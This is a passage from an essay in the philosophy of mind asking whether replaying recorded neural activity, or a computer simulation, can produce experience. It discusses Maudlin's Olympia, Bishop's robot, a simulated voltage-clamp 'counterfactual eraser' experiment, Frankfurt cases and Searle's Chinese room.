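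The replay would not follow the rules if she excited only A. The rules require the circuit to go from [0, 0, 0] to [1, 0, 0], but the controller makes both A and B fire. The state in which both neurons fire would have to stand for [1, 1, 0] when she excites both and for [1, 0, 0] when she excites only A, and no mapping can do that. Defining a neuron's state to include some trace of her choice, such as the extra current the controller needs to fire a neuron she hasn't excited, might rescue A and B, but it can't rescue C. Both neurons fire in either case, so C receives the same signals, and nothing in the region around C reflects what she did. Even the three steps that the replay goes through are unreliable, because if A and B happened to fire again after the recording ended, the controller would keep C silent.

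Chalmers says a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system. But his criterion for a cognitive system doesn't exclude people who are cut off from the world. He points out that the visual cortex of someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed would still respond if something stimulated it. The neurons in a replay are clamped, so they don't respond even to one another.

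Chalmers found that a system could meet the condition without really implementing the automaton if each of its parts stored a complete copy of the previous states of all the parts. With three parts, such a system would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, so none will ever exist. He would still like to exclude such systems, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open. He also accepts that one system can implement several automata at once, and that a computer running two suitable programs might therefore have two minds. Shagrir argues that such cases undermine the claim that implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind. Neither problem changes the conclusion about the replay, which doesn't implement the circuit at all.

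### Olympia

The replay fails because of what it would have done in other circumstances. Several years before Chalmers's paper, *Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) had argued that no experience could depend on what a system would have done in other circumstances. Maudlin's argument concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of instructions to read and change symbols on a tape, one at a time.

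Maudlin supposes that functionalists are right and that a clockwork machine, Klara, has a toothache whenever it runs a certain program on a certain tape. The tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0. During the toothache, Klara moves among the troughs in a complicated order, filling some and emptying others.

Maudlin first places the troughs Klara visits side by side, in the order it visits them. If Klara returns to a trough, he puts a second trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always contain the same symbol. Klara gets a map of the new positions, and the computation is unaffected. But on this run, Klara now just moves from left to right.

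He then replaces Klara with a much simpler device, an arm that slides along the row with a running hose. Wherever Klara would have emptied a trough, the arm knocks a rod that opens a drain. Wherever Klara would have left an empty trough empty, a barrier keeps the water out. The arm makes the same changes to the tape as Klara did. However, it would do the same thing whatever was in the troughs, so it is in effect a replay and isn't carrying out Klara's program.

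Finally, Maudlin adds machinery to handle the counterfactual cases that the arm can't. In each trough, a latch holds a float at the level the water had when Klara reached that point. A chain connects the float to a complete copy of Klara, which is in the state Klara was in at that step and is kept motionless by a block of wood between its gears. As the arm passes, it releases the latch. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays still. If not, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, that copy of Klara takes over and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the whole apparatus Olympia. Olympia does what the program requires whatever is on the tape, so by the usual standard it runs the program.

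If the tape is the original one, though, no float moves and no chain tightens. The copies of Klara, one or more for every step, stand still from beginning to end, and the only thing that happens is that the arm slides along the troughs and releases some latches. Maudlin argues that the following three claims can't all be true:

- Sufficiency: any system that runs the right program on the right tape has the toothache while it does so.
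- Necessity: a system has the toothache only if it performs some nontrivial computation.
- Supervenience: if two systems go through exactly the same physical activity over a period of time, they have the same experience during that time, if they have any.

The sufficiency claim implies that Olympia has a toothache. If someone disconnects the motionless copies of Klara, only an arm that follows a fixed course remains, and the necessity claim implies that it has no toothache. But the physical activity is the same whether or not the copies are connected, so the supervenience claim implies that the experience must be the same too.

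Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, points out that this argument doesn't need Putnam's conclusion about rocks. Maudlin accepts that a requirement about counterfactuals keeps rocks from computing everything, but he thinks the requirement itself causes the problem.

### Does idle machinery matter?

Functionalists can't give up the sufficiency claim, because it is their theory. Maudlin thinks that giving up the necessity claim would be almost as bad, since an arm that ignores its tape could then have a toothache, and computation would have little to do with having one. He therefore expects functionalists to attack the supervenience claim, and he tries to show how much they would have to give up by rejecting it.

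They might say that connecting the copies of Klara changes the physical activity because it changes what would happen in other circumstances. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball machine in which a ball launched from the same place at the same speed always follows the same path. Removing a few pins that the ball never comes near would change its path on some other launches, but it changes nothing about this launch.

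He also describes smaller changes to Olympia. In one, a thin piece of metal hangs between the gears of each copy of Klara without touching anything. If a float ever pulled out the wooden block, the gears would now jam on the metal, so Olympia no longer runs the program and, by the functionalist's standard, no longer has a toothache. In another, the chains slowly rust as Olympia repeats its run. Eventually they are so weak that they would break if a float pulled on them. No float ever does, but by the same standard Olympia has no toothache from that run onwards.

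Maudlin applies the same reasoning to the brain. Suppose a perfect recording device shows exactly the same firing in a person's brain on two occasions, but between them someone cut a synapse that played no part in the firing either time. Maudlin says a functionalist has to allow that the person may have been conscious the first time and not the second. This is less persuasive than the case of Olympia, because brains lose synapses all the time, and any sensible functionalist will describe the relevant computation coarsely enough that losing one makes no difference. The case would be a problem for functionalists only if someone cut a great many synapses.

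Maudlin says that the same physical activity brings the same experience. This doesn't support the signal claim, because the physical activity is different in a replay, where an electrode supplies the current that makes C fire. In a footnote, he discusses Zuboff's scattered brain, which he thinks poses no problem for computational theories. Once the cartridges are in place, one neuron would still have fired if another had stayed silent, so the neurons no longer run the brain's program. Maudlin himself thinks experience requires parts that actually act on one another. On that view, a brain made of silicon or even water pipes might be conscious, and a replay might not be.

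His argument implies that running the right program can't be enough for experience, because Olympia does that. But a computer simulation might still have experiences if the computer's parts really influenced one another in the same pattern as neurons.

### Deleting the instructions that a robot never uses

Olympia is an odd machine, so a functionalist might hope to exclude it with a special rule. Requiring a uniform mechanism, as Chalmers suggested, would probably do so, since the same step in Olympia can come from either a sliding arm or the gears of a clockwork machine. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes a similar argument starting from an ordinary program.

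He begins with an example from Alan Turing. A wheel turns through a third of a circle every second unless a brake holds it, and a lamp lights up when the wheel stops at one of its three positions. Each position has two rules, one for when the brake is on and one for when it is off. If the brake is always off, the wheel cycles through positions 1, 2 and 3, and half of the rules never apply. Likewise, any program whose input is known in advance can follow only one of its possible sequences of steps.

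Bishop then imagines a robot, R₁, whose program supposedly gives it a vivid experience of a red square that stays in front of its camera. An engineer deletes the branches of the program that R₁ doesn't take, one at a time, until only a fixed sequence of steps is left. The robot is then equivalent to another robot, R₂, that just goes through the same states in a fixed order. If R₂ has no experience, the experience must have faded or stopped at some point during the deletions. But each robot in the series differs from the one before only in lacking some instructions that neither would have used. Bishop finds it implausible that this could matter, and concludes that R₂ has the same experience as R₁.

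He modelled this on an argument by Chalmers in which someone's neurons are replaced by chips one by one. Chalmers objected that the two cases differ, because a brain made of chips still responds to its input, while R₂ doesn't. Bishop answers by imagining that R₁'s camera breaks so that the memory holding its latest image always contains a red square. R₁ no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program is unchanged and reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be unchanged too.

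This reply doesn't answer the objection. R₁ with a broken camera is like Chalmers's blind and deaf person. It no longer receives input from the world, but its program would still respond if the contents of the image memory changed. Once the engineer has deleted all the branches, the program wouldn't respond even to that change.

It also matters how she deletes a branch. The simulation of A, B and C checks whether the sum of C's inputs has reached the threshold. If she knows that A and B will both fire, she can delete only the instruction for what to do when the sum is too low. The computer then does exactly what it did before, including the check. She can also delete the check itself and tell C to fire. The check then no longer happens during the run, and C's firing no longer depends on the sum. Bishop's procedure removes the checks in this way, since it replaces each branching step with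 an unconditional one. A functionalist who thinks that actual causes matter can therefore say that the experience disappears along with the checks. That reply isn't available if only the unused instructions are deleted, but deleting only those doesn't turn R₁ into R₂.

Finally, Bishop argues that R₂ could be any physical system, since Putnam's mapping pairs R₁'s sequence of states with the states of a rock or a simple counter such as a car's mileometer. He concludes that if a program can give a robot experiences, experiences are everywhere. Someone could accept every deletion and still reject this last step, because a program without branches still holds the image of the red square in one part of the memory and passes it to other parts, while a mileometer has only a number that someone has chosen to pair with the image.

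### Projecting a recording onto a working computer

Maudlin and Bishop both replace a computation with something simpler, whereas Muhlestein, in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, leaves the computation running and superimposes a recording of it.

He imagines an emulation of the brain of a volunteer called Woody, running on an enormous grid of identical cells. Each cell has a light, detectors for the lights of its eight neighbours, and a small circuit. At each tick, the circuit turns the light on if exactly three neighbours are lit, leaves it as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns it off. These are the rules of John Conway's Game of Life, and a large enough grid that follows them can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. The emulation takes its random numbers from a table made in advance, so it does the same thing every time it runs with the same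 input. The experimenters give it the smell of a rose and ask whether it is conscious and whether it smells anything, and it says yes to both.

They then film the lights, reset the grid, run the emulation again with the same input, and project the film onto the grid so that each cell receives its own recorded light. Some of the projected light scatters into the neighbouring detectors. If a cell is dark when the film shows it lit, its neighbours will detect light anyway, so the grid can no longer respond properly to a different input. But on this run the film always matches the cells, so every detector gives the same reading as before and every circuit works out its next state in the usual way. The experimenters can also dim the cells' own lights to keep the total brightness the same.

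If experience depends on how the grid would respond to other inputs, Woody's experience should stop when the projector comes on. Muhlestein then adds a device that watches the input and switches the projector off if anything unexpected arrives. The grid can now respond correctly to any input, so the experience should come back, even though the device never intervenes. He also imagines a version without the device, in which the experimenters promise to switch the projector off before they change the input. How conscious Woody is would then depend on how reliably they keep their promises.

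Something similar could happen with the voltage clamp. If a clamped neuron already follows the recording by itself, the clamp injects no current, but it would have prevented the neuron from departing from the recording. Gidon and colleagues later simulated this case in a small network.

Muhlestein goes too far in thinking that anyone who says the projector removes Woody's experience needs a non-physical explanation. A grid with a projector is physically different from a grid without one, and a projector with a device that can switch it off is physically different from one without. The functionalist only has to give up the narrower claim that experience depends only on physical activity. She may say that it also depends on how the parts are arranged and what they can do, which are physical facts too. Integrated information theory is already a view of roughly this kind. But she still has to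 explain why a switch that never operates should affect what Woody smells.

Someone who thinks that actual causes matter can more easily tell a computation from a recording here. With the projector on, light from each cell still reaches its neighbours and contributes to their readings, so the cells still act on one another, though they don't need the film's help. In one of Muhlestein's variations, the experimenters disconnect the cells' own lights and leave only the film. The detectors and circuits still work and the pattern of light is the same, but no cell affects another, so this is a true replay. Muhlestein thinks such variations blur the line between a computation and a recording of it. By the standard of actual causes, the line is fairly clear in these two cases, but it is harder to draw if only some of the cells lose their lights, or if each light supplies only a small share of what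 its neighbours detect.

### Replies to Maudlin

In *Conscious Computations* (1993), Hardcastle replies that Maudlin's argument would also prove that multiplication isn't a computation, which nobody would accept. The example is a machine made of water tanks that multiplies any two numbers, with the water level in each tank representing a number. If one of the two numbers always happens to be zero, the machine only ever empties tanks, which a much simpler device could do. The extra tanks and floats that would handle other numbers never move, but without them the machine wouldn't be running a multiplication program.

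According to Hardcastle, Maudlin confuses doing a particular calculation with running a program. Multiplying six by zero on one occasion depends only on what happens on that occasion, while running a multiplication program also depends on what the machine would do with other numbers. Similarly, she thinks, having a particular experience depends only on what the brain is doing at the time, but being a conscious system also depends on what it would do in other circumstances. She therefore rejects the necessity claim for single experiences, and accepts that Maudlin's sliding arm has the toothache even though it isn't a conscious system.

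Hardcastle's reply is the only one that supports the signal claim. If a sliding arm can have a toothache, a brain whose activity is replayed can surely see green. But her view also has stranger consequences. She says that if the wind blew the leaves in her garden into an arrangement that matched the state of her brain when she woke up, the leaves would briefly have the experience of waking up. Most functionalists adopted requirements about counterfactuals precisely to avoid such conclusions.

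The comparison with multiplication is also weaker than it looks. Muhlestein considers the same objection and says that it begs the question. Everyone agrees that the machine gives the right answer. The dispute is over whether an experience comes with it, and multiplication involves nothing comparable that could be missing. Maudlin likewise separates abilities such as intelligence from experiences such as a toothache. Whether a machine is "really multiplying" may be more like whether someone is intelligent than whether someone has a toothache. If so, it is no surprise that the answer depends on parts that aren't moving.

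In his 1991 reply to Maudlin, Barnes focused on what causes a machine's steps. In a real computation, the symbols on the tape help cause the next step. In Olympia's run they don't, because the arm would have done the same thing without the floats and copies of Klara. Barnes can therefore accept all three of Maudlin's claims and deny that Olympia performs the computation on that run. The motionless copies give Olympia the right counterfactuals without supplying the right causes. By the same standard, an ordinary simulation computes but a replay doesn't. The piece of metal and the rusty chains also make no difference on this view, because they never affected the arm. The difficulty is explaining what makes something a cause without appealing to what would have happened in its absence, which is the most common way to explain causation. Maudlin might also reply that Barnes has conceded his point,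 since Maudlin too concluded that a theory of experience needs active causes as well as a program.

In a 2008 paper, Klein tried to reach a similar result with dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as a glass's tendency to break. On his account, whether a computation takes place depends on the dispositions of the active parts and how these change during the run. A system can then run a program on some inputs without being equipped for all the others. Connecting idle machinery to the sliding arm makes no difference to what it computes, which removes the conflict with the supervenience claim. Klein rejects the premise, shared by Maudlin and Chalmers, that running a program requires a system to follow the whole table of instructions.

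Bartlett argued in 2012 that Klein's attempt fails, and he rejects none of Maudlin's claims. He thinks computational theories of experience face a dilemma. If they don't require a system to be sensitive to its inputs, they imply that rocks and pails of water can have experiences. If they do require it, they make experience depend on things that don't happen.

Barnes's proposal is the most promising way out of this dilemma because it requires sensitivity only in the parts that cause the activity. In the live circuit, C is sensitive to A because of the synapse through which A's spike makes C fire. In Olympia, the sensitivity belongs to floats and chains that contribute nothing to the arm's movement. Someone who holds this view can therefore deny experience to the rock, the replay and Olympia because each lacks something in the actual run. She also avoids making a toothache depend on a part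 that does nothing during the run, such as a rusty chain, though she still hasn't shown that experience consists of causes of this kind.

### The table that stores every answer

A recording gives the right output for one input. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a device that stores the right output for every possible series of inputs. Its memory is an enormous tree of outputs that someone has worked out beforehand. The device only follows the branches that match its inputs and reads out the output it finds.

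Such a table would be impossibly large. Even the circuit of three neurons has four possible inputs at each tick, so after n ticks there are 4ⁿ possible input histories. At one tick per millisecond, the number of histories exceeds 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, after 133 milliseconds.

The table passes any test based only on inputs and outputs, and unlike a replay, it would have given a different answer to a different input. It may also satisfy Chalmers's condition for automata whose states have no parts, since every history of inputs leaves it at a different place in the tree. The tree eventually runs out of branches, but Chalmers notes that a human life is finite too. He finds it troubling that such a table might be as conscious as a person. This is one of his reasons for requiring states with separate parts that affect one another, which the tree lacks.

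Someone could add the missing parts by storing in a table how every neuron fires for every history of inputs, and using the table to drive real neurons. A, B and C would then fire correctly whatever inputs the experimenter gave A and B. But if she excited both and then stopped A from firing, the table would still make C fire, because its entries depend only on the inputs, not on whether A actually fired.

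A different kind of table would pass this test as well. In this version, a controller detects which of the three neurons are firing and which inputs are arriving, looks up that combination among the circuit's 32 rules, and sets each neuron accordingly. If someone silences A, the controller detects that A is silent and does not make C fire. C's next state depends on A's present one, so this device meets Chalmers's condition even though it looks up every step. A computer that runs a simulation may work in the same way.

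## A computer experiment with replay in a five-neuron network

In Maudlin's Olympia, idle machinery gives a device responses it would otherwise lack. In 2025, Gidon and colleagues asked whether an idle device can do the reverse and take responses away from a network that is working normally. They simulated a small network of neurons, recorded its activity, and replayed the recording into it.

### The network and the recording

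The network is a drastically simplified visual system. A light sensor takes the place of the eyes and switches two input nodes on and off. The nodes represent the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. The model's cortex consists of five identical neurons, a to e, in a ring. One node sends spikes to a and the other to b. Each cortical neuron also receives synapses from the three before it in the ring, so d receives them from a, b and c.

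Each neuron has simulated sodium and potassium channels that produce its spikes. When a spike arrives at a synapse, its effect on the next cell builds up over 2 milliseconds and then dies away with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Neurons in a ring could keep exciting one another forever, so each spike also halves the strength of the cortical synapses it reaches. These synapses recover with a time constant of one second.

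Green light turns on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red light turns on only b's node and blue light only a's, and in each case only that node's neuron fires. A single active neuron can't make its neighbours fire, just as A alone couldn't make C fire in the circuit of three neurons.

Gidon and colleagues call this response to colours a "hue-computation". They assume for the sake of argument that experience depends on it, but don't claim that five neurons see green. A reader who thinks experience requires a global workspace, or the brain's processing of its own states, can substitute that computation. The computation must be "core", meaning that it can't change without changing experience. In a car, the engine is core to moving, but the motor that winds down the windows is not.

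The simulation can't provide evidence for or against a link with experience, because that link is assumed at the start and nothing in the program measures whether experience is present. The simulation can show that the set-up is coherent, and in particular that a device can fix everything a network does without acting on it.

### Overwriting activity and correcting it

The program recorded the voltage of every cortical neuron at every time step while the light was green. There are two ways to replay such a recording. A feedforward replay sets each neuron's voltage to the recorded value, regardless of its synaptic input. A feedback replay uses a simulated voltage clamp, which injects current only when a neuron's voltage differs from the recorded value.

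The current that an ideal clamp injects is easy to work out. A neuron's own channels open and close with its voltage, so they pass the same current as before if the voltage takes the same course. The clamp only has to make up for any change in the current from the synapses:

I_clamp = I_rec − I_now

Here I_rec is the synaptic current the neuron received at that point in the recording, and I_now is the synaptic current it receives during the replay. The five cortical neurons spike exactly as they did in the recording, so they send one another the same currents. I_now can therefore differ from I_rec only if the input nodes send different currents.

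| Light during the replay of "green" | Without the clamp | With the clamp | Clamp current into a | Clamp current into b | Clamp current into c, d and e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no neuron fires | all five fire | replaces the missing input | replaces the missing input | zero |
| red | only b fires | all five fire | replaces the missing input | zero | zero |
| green | all five fire | all five fire | zero | zero | zero |

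Gidon and colleagues show the simulated currents for neurons a and b. In the dark, the clamp's current into b was identical to the current b's input node had supplied during the recording.

A feedforward replay causes every spike, as people often imagine all replays do. With an ideal feedback clamp, however, c, d and e still fire because of currents from their neighbours, even in the dark, and the clamp only replaces the input from the eyes. If someone disconnected or rewired the neurons, the clamp would also supply whatever current was missing, and all five would fire as before.

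During a feedback replay, the synapses may not control the firing, but they still supply most of the current that drives it. When they are blocked, the electrodes supply all of it. This difference gives some support to the people in Schapiro's poll who accepted the replay but rejected the version with blocked synapses.

### A clamp that does nothing

Gidon and colleagues are most interested in the last row of the table, where the subject sees a green light while the clamp replays "green". The network's activity matches the recording without intervention, so the clamp injects no current. The input nodes fire at random times, so the activity matches only if they repeat their earlier spikes exactly. A program can ensure this by reusing the same random numbers.

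Gidon and colleagues distinguish two ways for a clamp to do nothing. In "Nothing type I" the amplifier is off. In "Nothing type II" it is on, but the voltages already match the recording. The neurons behave identically in both cases, and each spike has the same effects on the other neurons. The cases differ only in what would have happened under another light. Red light would have made b fire alone with the amplifier off, but would have made all five neurons fire with it on. They call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because it removes these alternatives and, in type II, changes nothing else.

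They then argue that functionalists face a paradox. Suppose experience depends on computation, and a computation includes the steps a system would have taken with other inputs. Then switching on the clamp changes the computation, so it may change or end the experience. But it is hard to believe that switching on the clamp could stop someone from seeing green when it does nothing to her brain.

Muhlestein meant the projector to show something similar, but it added light to the cells' detectors. The clamp makes the argument cleaner because it adds nothing.

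Changing the input can also remove the alternatives. Suppose the subject wears glasses that turn every colour into green. Her cortex will now respond in the same way to every light, as it does with the clamp on. Functionalists would say that the glasses don't affect her experience of green, because her cortex could still respond differently if it received a different signal. With the clamp on, it could not, so on their view the clamp would affect her experience, even though a green light could produce identical brain activity in both cases.

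### Is the clamp part of the system?

A functionalist could accept that the experience changes and explain this by saying that the clamp has become part of the system. Gidon and colleagues also argue that the clamp becomes part of the system, using the example of a Turing machine. In a feedforward replay, the machine carries out a recorded list of writes and moves and never uses its table of rules. In a feedback replay, the machine follows its rules, and the replay device corrects it only if it departs from the list.

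If the tape is the original one, the device never has to correct anything. But if someone gives the machine a different tape, it will still write what is on the list. A correct description of which step follows which therefore has to include the device, and many states in the rule table can no longer occur. Gidon and colleagues conclude that the device alters the machine's rules even when it is idle, and that the size of the change depends on how many of the machine's states the recorded run used.

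The interference test that Kanai and Ma use gives the same result. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), which sets out the theory behind their paper, lists magnetic stimulation of the brain, optogenetics and small lesions as examples of interference. Suppose an experimenter briefly injects a current meant to stop neuron a from firing during the green light. If the amplifier is off, the neurons that depend on a lose some of their input, but if it is on, the clamp cancels the current and a fires anyway, so by this test the two "Nothings" are different systems.

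The functionalist might also appeal to information. The network has four possible inputs (both nodes, either one alone, or neither), and each produces a different firing pattern. If all four are equally likely, the pattern carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the input. With the clamp on, the pattern is always the same, so it carries none. But with the green glasses on, it also carries no information about the light outside, and the functionalist said that the glasses make no difference. So she would have to mean the information that neurons carry about one another, which the clamp removes and the glasses don't.

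This position is consistent, but hard to believe. In the green-on-green case, unlike in an ordinary replay, the subject's own neurons cause her to report a green light in the usual way. If switching on the amplifier dims her experience, she can't notice, because noticing would require some neuron to do something different.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to consciousness in digital computers, cites the experiment for the view that experience should depend on what the brain actually does. It adds Klein's point that anaesthesia presumably works by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, not ones that would have stayed idle. This fits the view but doesn't establish it, because nobody has tested a drug that blocks only idle mechanisms. The survey also notes that not everyone shares the view, since integrated information theory counts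 inactive elements too.

### Dispositions that the clamp hides

A functionalist could instead deny that the clamp changes the computation. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break if someone drops it. Likewise, the clamp might prevent the neurons from responding to red light without removing their ability to respond.

*Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) explains the philosophical terms for the two possibilities, "fink" and "antidote". A fink destroys the internal structure behind a disposition when something triggers it, so the disposition is lost. An antidote leaves the structure intact and interrupts the process that leads from the trigger to the result. The clamp is an antidote because, under red light, it only adds current and doesn't alter any neuron's channels or synapses.

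The published theory closest to this reply is the dispositional account in Klein's (2008) *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, which responds to Maudlin. It ties computing to changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. An amplifier that sits outside the neurons and injects no current does not affect those properties. On this account, the subject's brain performs the same computation whether the amplifier is on or off, and functionalists can say that her experience is the same too.

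*Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* (Bartlett, 2012) rejects Klein's account. Applying the account to the clamp also raises two difficulties. One is that the line between a mask and a part isn't sharp. If the foam hardens and sticks to the glass, the result is a tough object with some glass in it. Similarly, an engineer could replace the clamp with artificial channels in each neuron's membrane that hold its voltage to the recording. These channels would presumably be part of the neuron, but in the green-on-green case they would pass no more current than the amplifier did. The subject's experience would then depend on how the engineer had attached an idle device.

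The other difficulty is that the neurons also keep their hidden dispositions during a feedforward replay, because their channels and synapses remain even though the replay overwrites everything they do. If having the right dispositions were enough, that replay would produce the experience too, and so would a brain under an anaesthetic that only masked its neurons' responses. A functionalist has to add that the neurons must be using their dispositions. Klein's emphasis on activity suggests the same requirement.

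### Causes that are actually at work

The most promising reply applies Barnes's answer to Maudlin, which is that a computation depends on the causes at work during a particular run. In the green-on-green case, the light activates the input nodes, the nodes make a and b fire, and a and b help to make c fire. This all happens with the amplifier on, so the computation takes place, the clamp doesn't affect it, and no paradox arises.

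Other functionalist theories can lead to the same conclusion. Hardcastle distinguishes a particular calculation from a program, and by that distinction the clamp affects only the program. On Klein's account, the network can compute its response to green without a working response to red. Kanai and Ma, discussing Olympia, require the parts that carry a system's counterfactuals to be active in producing its present state. They say that idle devices don't become part of a system just because an observer can describe what they would have done.

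Kanai and Ma's theory, however, has conflicting implications for the clamp. The clamp is idle, so it shouldn't count as part of the network. But Kanai and Ma also identify a system by how it responds to interference, and the clamp would prevent the network from responding. They could avoid the conflict by asking how the neurons would respond with the clamp removed. They would then agree with Barnes about this case.

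a and b can cause c to fire even if the clamp would have made it fire without them. Someone might deny this on the grounds that one event causes another only if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. But that test gives the wrong answer whenever there is a backup. If a marksman kills a man, he has caused the death even if a second marksman was ready to shoot had he missed. Gidon and colleagues avoid the test too, explicitly adopting a mechanistic view of causation when they say that cause and effect survive in the green-on-green case. That makes it harder for them to deny a functionalist the same view.

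This reply may force a functionalist to accept that the subject sees green during an ideal feedback replay in the dark. In that replay, a and b still help to make c fire, and c helps to make d and e fire. If she cares only about actual causes, she has to say that most of the computation still takes place, with electrodes in place of the eyes. She can still deny that there is an experience of green in a feedforward replay, a replay with blocked synapses, or a recording in a file. The signal claim gains a little support, but only because the neurons are still acting on one another.

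Silent neurons are a bigger problem for a theory of actual causes. If the clamp replays "red" under a red light, it again injects no current, and only b fires. This differs from the response to green largely in that a, c, d and e are silent, and a silent neuron sends no signal that could be one of the causes. Yet *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* points out that an artificial neuron carries information even when it doesn't fire. The theory therefore has to explain how silence contributes to a computation, which is hard to do without mentioning that the neuron could have fired.

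### The clamp in noisy tissue

In the simulation, the program can repeat a run exactly, so the clamp doesn't need to do anything. Living neurons can't repeat their activity exactly, because ion channels open and close at random and synapses sometimes fail to release neurotransmitter. Gidon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could replay this noise at the molecular level, but they say the clamp could cancel the present noise's effects on each neuron's voltage and reproduce those of the recorded noise.

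Strictly speaking, "Nothing type II" doesn't occur in a living brain, because the clamp has to supply the difference between the noise currents in the recording and the replay. If these currents are independent and equally strong, with variance σ², their difference has variance 2σ², so the clamp's current would typically be √2, or about 1.4, times as large as the noise itself. Much of the time this would hardly matter. But when a neuron is close to its threshold, a small current can determine whether and when it fires, and the clamp would then be helping to produce the activity.

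One could build a more tolerant clamp that acts only if a spike comes too early, too late or not at all. This seems fair to functionalists, since Kanai and Ma say that requiring an exact match is too strict for noisy brains and that very fine differences shouldn't count. Such a clamp could stay idle for a while by chance. Suppose each spike has a 90% chance of falling within the tolerance, independently of the others. If five neurons fire ten spikes each, the chance that the clamp never acts is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. Gidon and colleagues suggest trying the replay on five neurons in a dish. With enough repetitions, researchers might see a few runs in which the clamp stays idle, but they never would with billions of neurons.

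Noise therefore prevents anyone from doing the green-on-green experiment on a person. Computational functionalism still faces the problem, because it also applies to computers. Muhlestein's emulation of Woody, for example, repeats itself exactly, and an idle clamp would raise the same question about its experience. A theory in which experience requires true randomness could avoid the problem, but Gidon and colleagues leave such theories aside.

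Even in a computer, the clamp adds operations although its output is zero. At each step, the program reads the recorded voltage, subtracts the present one, and adds a current of zero to the neuron. A functionalist could cite these extra operations as a change in the physical activity, but they have no effect on the simulated neurons, so they don't help explain why the subject's experience would change.

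### Frankfurt's device

Gidon and colleagues compare the eraser with a device that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in 1969. In Frankfurt's example, a man called Jones plans to do something immoral. Without his knowledge, someone has put a device in his brain that will make him do it if he changes his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so the device stays idle. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for what he did, even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

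Frankfurt's device only has to secure the outcome, no matter which neurons it uses, while the eraser prescribes the activity of every neuron. Gidon and colleagues imagine replacing the device with the eraser, which sits idle in Jones's head when he acts. Frankfurt would still hold Jones responsible. But a functionalist who thinks experience requires alternatives may have to say that Jones acted voluntarily while less conscious than usual, or perhaps not conscious at all. Gidon and colleagues ask whether the functionalist can then still hold him responsible.

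The comparison is a problem only for functionalists who think the clamp changes the computation. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt can say that Jones is responsible because responsibility depends on how he actually came to act, and the idle device played no part in that. A functionalist can say the same about experience. The cases differ somewhat, because responsibility is partly a matter of how other people should treat Jones, and experience isn't. But if the comparison favours anyone, it favours those who think only the causes at work matter.

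### Natural counterfactuals

Gidon and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that "natural counterfactuals" may determine experience, rather than computational ones. A brain and a computer might perform the same computation under normal conditions but would react differently to a change in temperature, acidity or pressure. These reactions depend on what a system is made of and how it is built. Gidon and colleagues say nobody could erase them without changing the brain's physical structure or dynamics.

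It isn't clear that the neurons would keep their natural counterfactuals in Gidon and colleagues' own experiment. Warming a neuron by a few degrees makes its channels open and close faster, which changes the shape of its spikes. A clamp would cancel this change by holding the voltage to the recording, so it would prevent the electrical part of the brain's natural reaction to heat, again without altering the brain. If nobody warmed the brain, the clamp would still rule out this reaction, without injecting any current. Gidon and colleagues could answer that the neurons keep their natural dispositions even if the clamp stops them from showing. But a functionalist can say the same about the neurons' response to red light.

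The proposal also does not solve the original puzzle. If it is strange for a person's experience of green to depend on how her brain would have responded to a red light she never saw, it is just as strange for it to depend on how her brain would have responded to a fever she never had.

Gidon and colleagues think their work suggests that people are more likely to attribute consciousness to machines that lack it than to overlook it in machines that have it. The experiment gives little support for this. At most, it counts against the version of functionalism in which unused alternatives matter, and a machine could be conscious even if that version is false. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* sorts objections into three grades by how much they threaten the possibility of consciousness in digital computers, and it puts the problem of counterfactuals in the mildest. To rule out experience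 in a computer, someone would have to show that the brain's material matters in its own right, which an idle clamp on simulated neurons can't do.

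## Arguments over whether a simulated brain is only a description of a brain

In a simulation, unlike a replay, each simulated neuron fires because of what the others do, so the usual functionalist objection to a replay doesn't apply. But someone can still deny that a simulated brain has experiences, on the grounds that the computer only describes a brain in great detail.

### Simulated storms and simulated stomachs

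Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched, and a simulation of a fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood. Nobody expects to get milk by simulating lactation, or sugar by simulating photosynthesis. In a 1990 article he added that a simulated stomach can't digest pizza. He asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything, and he thought the same about simulations of pain and love.

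These examples show only that simulating something isn't always enough to produce it, so Searle needs another argument. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers to written questions are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, since the man could run any program and still understand nothing.

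Searle also considers a program that simulates the firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man now operates a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He looks up which valves to turn, and the right answers come out. Searle thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. He replies to anyone who disagrees that the man could in principle memorise the whole system and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. Everything would then be inside the man, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. According to Searle, the pipes reproduce the formal structure of the firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

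Chalmers (2012) replies in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, that the man only keeps the system running. Two systems now share one head, and there is no reason why the man should have the other system's experiences. This is a good reply, because much happens in a person's head without her knowledge. Her visual cortex detects edges, for example, even if she has never heard of edge detection. The man's ignorance of Chinese is therefore weak evidence about a system with as many parts as a brain.

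### Is experience more like digestion or learning?

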